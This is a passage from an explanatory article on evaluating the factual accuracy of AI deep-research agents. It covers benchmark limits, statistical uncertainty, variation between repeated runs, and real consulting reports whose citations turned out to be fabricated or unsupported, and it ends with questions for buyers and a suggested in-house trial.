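| Recall from user's files | 23.9% | 20.2% | 27.4% | 25.4% |
| Necessary documents cited | 36.3% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| Overall score | 48.3 | 48.0 | 57.1 | 57.8 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that saved pages can reliably replace live search. The two overall scores support this, since neither changed by more than a point. But Qwen3-235B's overall score stayed level partly because a 5.3-point gain in recall from web pages offset an 8.3-point loss in citation coverage.

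The test is also too small to detect modest changes in factual accuracy. The whole benchmark has only 50 English tasks. If the researchers had used all 50, and accuracy on a single task typically moved by 15 percentage points, up or down, between the two setups, the average change would be uncertain by about four points in either direction. The results are good evidence that live search doesn't lower these two models' accuracy by 15 or 20 points, but a real drop of three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

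Nor would the test reveal whether live search led the agents to repeat more false pages, because factual accuracy here measures only support.

A drawback of testing on the live web is that two agents may not see the same material. *DR Tulu* (2025), which introduced the open research model of that name, found that a search engine gave noticeably different results for the same query sent twice within a short time, and that the results differed even more after a week. If a tester ran one agent in March and another in April, part of the gap between their scores could come from changes in the search results.

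Leakage is another problem because the tasks and files of both benchmarks are public. Newer models may have trained on them, and an agent with web access might find them online. Prior exposure to a planted fact could help an agent find it, which could raise its insight recall. Evaluators could check for this by changing the planted figures. For example, one task links 85% of a grocery chain's transactions to loyalty accounts. If evaluators changed that figure to 78%, an agent that still reported 85% would be working from memory.

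### The system tested and the system in use

Benchmark results often cover older models than the ones now on sale. The agent that scored 83.6% ran on GPT-5, and Xie and colleagues tested models from 2025. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it reports scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test (*GPT-6 Astra*). This stronger model probably makes fewer mistakes in research reports too, but neither test measures whether 100 claims in a report match their sources.

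Companies do publish factuality results for newer models, but often for much shorter answers:

- OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a site that examines company claims, points out that the prompts came from OpenAI's own test set. The figure is also relative. It could mean a fall from 10% to about 5% or from 1% to about 0.5%.
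- Claude Mythos Preview gave wrong answers to 12.1% of the questions in a multilingual test, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results. It answered "Unsure" to another 55.2%. Declining to answer is often sensible for a single question, but a report that declined to cover half its subject would be of little use.

Even with the same model, a different search tool can change the results considerably. Xie and colleagues compared BM25, an older method that matches keywords, with a method that searches by similarity of meaning. Switching to BM25 lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's citation coverage from 49.5% to 31.3% and GPT-4.1's from 36.2% to 22.6%. Gemini also cited more of the necessary documents when its search component had more rounds, 21% with one round and 51% with five. A company that connects a high-scoring model to an old keyword search of its own files may therefore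 not get the published score.

Letting an agent search more can also make its answers more complete but less well supported. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied a system at Adobe that answers questions about software products. They compared an agent that chooses its own searches with a simpler system that searches once. The agent's answers were much more complete (97.0% against 74.4%), but the retrieved documents supported a smaller share of its claims (82.9% against 95.7%). GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers didn't check its grades against human grades.

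### From claims to reports

A user relies on a whole report, and a report can contain an error even when nearly all its claims are right. Suppose each claim has the same chance p of being right, and errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't make another more likely. Then for a report with n claims:

- chance that every claim is right = pⁿ

| Chance that each claim is right | Average errors in 100 claims | Chance that all 10 claims are right | Chance that all 100 claims are right |
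|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 95% of its claims right would therefore produce a flawless 100-claim report about once in 170 attempts. To have a 90% chance of producing a flawless report, it would need to get 99.9% of its claims right.

Results for GPT-5.2 show the same effect on a smaller scale. The news site Aigazine reports that in OpenAI's tests, 0.8% of individual claims were false, but 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. If errors were independent and every false claim counted as major, responses with about seven claims each would produce this result. At the same error rate, a report with 100 claims would contain at least one error more often than not.

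Errors in real reports are rarely independent. An agent that misreads one source may make five false claims from it. Suppose a report has 20 sources with five claims each, and the agent gets either all five right or all five wrong. If it handles each source correctly 95% of the time, each claim is still right 95% of the time, but the chance of a flawless report is 36%, compared with 0.6% if errors were independent. But the faulty reports average about eight errors instead of five.

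In the extreme case, 19 reports out of 20 are perfect and one is entirely wrong, which would again give a score of 95%. A user could cope with a few scattered errors by checking the important claims, but might not notice that one report had misunderstood the question.

The severity of an error matters too. Suppose the grocery chain compares two agents, each of which writes a report with 99 minor claims and one claim about the deadline. An error in a minor claim costs the chain $100, and a wrong deadline costs $500,000.

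| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error in each minor claim | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of a wrong deadline | 0.1% | 2% |
| Average share of claims that are right | 95% | 99% |
| Average cost of errors per report | $995 | $10,099 |

Agent B has the better score, but its errors do ten times as much harm. A buyer can't tell this from the two averages and would need to know how often each agent gets the decisive claims wrong. Those claims may be harder than the rest because they often combine several sources.

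An omission can be just as costly, and it doesn't appear in this calculation at all.

### What 100 tasks can establish

A benchmark's average would change if its creators had picked different tasks. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

- standard error = standard deviation of the task scores / √(number of tasks)

The GPT-5 agent's five factuality scores in *DRBench* have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, which is roughly how far a typical task's score lies from the average. If the other tasks vary as much, the standard error of the average over 100 tasks is 1.4 points, so the average is uncertain by about three points either way.

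OpenAI Deep Research scored 2.3 points higher than Gemini on factuality, so a different set of 100 tasks might have reversed their order. Testing both agents on the same tasks makes the comparison somewhat more reliable, because a hard task lowers both scores. But *DRBench* lists only 27 public web pages as the basis of its questions. Tasks that share a page are probably similar, so the 100 tasks may provide less information than 100 unrelated ones.

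Knowing an agent's average score precisely doesn't make its individual reports predictable. With thousands of tasks, the chain could know that average to within half a point and still receive a report that scored 50%.

Rare, serious errors are especially hard to rule out. Suppose evaluators read 100 reports and find no serious errors. If 3% of the agent's reports contain one, the chance of finding none in 100 is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none is therefore compatible with nearly 3% of reports containing a serious error, which would mean about 30 bad reports a year for a company that orders 1,000 a year.

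### The same question, asked again

An agent can also produce different reports from the same request. Gupta and colleagues asked Adobe's system each of 739 questions ten times and checked whether it found the documentation page with the answer.

| Result | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Found the page in all ten runs | 50.9% |
| Found it in some runs but not others | 18.5% |
| Never found it | 30.6% |

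In an average run, the system found the right page for 61.5% of the questions. If runs had been independent, with that chance of success on every question, it would have found the page in all ten runs for fewer than 1% of them. Instead, the failures were mostly concentrated in particular questions. Running the agent again could help with the 18.5% of questions where it found the page in only some runs, but not with the 30.6% where it never did, although another page may have answered some of those.

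The researchers also compared the answers from every pair of runs. A language model classified about 24% of the pairs as giving different answers. In 44% of these pairs, the runs first diverged in how they searched, for example because one began with four searches and the other with three.

Long reports seem to vary much more. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, sent Google Deep Research the same cybersecurity request ten times. A typical report named 162 companies, products, hacker groups and other entities and cited 79 web addresses. The researchers measured how much two reports had in common:

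- overlap = items in both reports / items in at least one of them

The median overlap was 0.12 for entities and just over 0.01 for web addresses, so two typical reports would share about 35 entities but only one or two sources. Checking every source in one report would therefore be almost no help in checking the next. Both reports could still be right, because different pages can support the same claim and a broad subject has many reasonable examples. The study used one request and one agent, so other subjects may give more consistent results.

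Repeated runs can disagree even without differences in search. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave agents simulated data and asked them to decide whether investment returns were predictable. Two runs on the same data reached opposite conclusions 12% to 20% of the time, depending on which of three strong models the agent used.

Averages over many tasks are much steadier than single answers, because lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel out. When Xie and colleagues ran three of their models three times, the standard deviation of the overall score was only 0.8 to 1.3 points. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests how well agents find and organise research papers. It found more variation when agents had to search than when they were given the papers, but the strongest and weakest agents stayed the same.

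A one-point variation between runs still matters when two agents have close scores. Xie and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between their top two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.7. But with the 64,000-token collections, the overall scores differ by only 0.9 points, and each model's score varies by about 0.8 points between runs. If the true gap is 0.9 points, running each model once more would reverse their order roughly one time in five.

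Grading also adds variation to benchmark scores. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools and images, success rates had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points across repeated runs and 0.8 to 1.0 points across repeated gradings of the same runs.

Small improvements therefore take many runs to confirm, and a one-point gain in a single run is very weak evidence. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues of 500 coding tasks, in which detecting a two-point gain took about 9 runs and a one-point gain about 36. A benchmark with 100 tasks would need five times as many runs if its results varied as much per task.

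### Evidence from real use

Tests of commercial products give some idea of how agents behave outside research benchmarks. In early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism took extracts from 200 news articles and asked eight AI search tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The center chose extracts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

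Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested whether AI search tools could identify an article. The tools rarely declined to answer when they couldn't find it, and several invented links or cited copies on other sites. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. Identifying one article is much simpler than writing a report, so these failures suggested that the tools would also do badly on longer work. But the tools are now nearly two years old, and they weren't deep-research agents.

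More recent evidence comes from *Total Experience*, a report the consulting firm KPMG published in October 2025 on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero, which makes tools for detecting AI-written text and false citations, examined the report's 45 citations and assessed whether the sources it could identify supported the claims that cited them. The table combines the two sets of verdicts.

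| Citation | Number | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Matches a real source but has wrong details | 28 | 11 | 5 | 12 |
| Too vague to match with a source | 12 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Only 12 of the 33 identifiable sources fully supported their claims. Of the five accurate citations, only one fully supported its claim, so checking that the references were real would have missed most of the problem.

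The errors were also clustered. Of the 14 unsupported claims, 11 cited a source that didn't describe AI agents. One source was a 2019 railway press release, and another mentioned only human "agents". The same mistake recurred on the report's main subject, which would be much more harmful than 11 unrelated errors.

KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had all told the Financial Times that its descriptions of their AI systems were wrong (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). A KPMG spokesperson, quoted by the accounting news site Going Concern, said the firm expects its staff to check content and sources.

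GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool found the case studies and that nobody checked them. GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it benefits from finding errors, but it published its verdict on every citation for others to examine. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), it is unconfirmed which tool KPMG used and for how much of the report. The case therefore isn't evidence against any particular agent.

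Other cases show that false references can get past professional review:

- A Deloitte report on healthcare staffing for a Canadian province cited fake studies under real researchers' names, according to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*.
- PwC published several reports with fabricated citations and fake footnotes between 2024 and 2026, according to TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations*.
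- Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, describes allegations of up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies.
- GPTZero also found invented citations in papers that had passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as Fortune (2026) reported.

These cases don't give an error rate, because investigators look for bad reports and nobody knows how many accurate ones people wrote with the same tools. But they show that a user can't count on colleagues or reviewers to catch an agent's errors.

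A false report can also mislead other agents. GPTZero found that newspapers, trade websites, ChatGPT and Gemini had all repeated material from the KPMG report. An agent that later found the report would be reading a misleading document from a well-known publisher. In controlled tests, agents often adopted false conclusions from such sources.

### What to ask of a published score

A buyer who sees a factuality score should ask the company or researchers behind it:

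- Which version of the agent did you test, when, and with what search tool and access to files?
- Does a claim pass because its source supports it or because it is true, and what happens to claims without a citation?
- How did the agent do on the tasks most like ours, and what was its worst result?
- How many reports contained an error that would have changed the reader's decision?
- How much did the score change when you ran the agent again?
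- How often did people disagree with the grader about this agent's claims?
- Were the tasks public before the model's training ended, and does anyone who ran the test also sell the agent?

For a distractor-avoidance score, the buyer should also ask whether the distractors were irrelevant or supported a false answer, and how many of the needed facts the agent found.

The grocery chain can learn more by running a small trial. It could choose 20 questions that its staff have already answered, using its own files, and run the agent three times on each. Someone who knows the answers could then check the claims that would affect a decision and look for missing facts. The repeated runs would show how much the reports on each question vary, but the 60 runs wouldn't count as 60 independent tests.

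Such a trial can quickly expose a bad agent. If five of the 20 questions led to a serious error, the chain would have good reason to choose another product. But the trial can't prove that an agent is safe, because an agent that makes a serious error on 14% of questions would have about a 5% chance of answering all 20 without one. Whichever agent it chose, the chain would still need to check the traceability deadline with the FDA before spending money to meet it.
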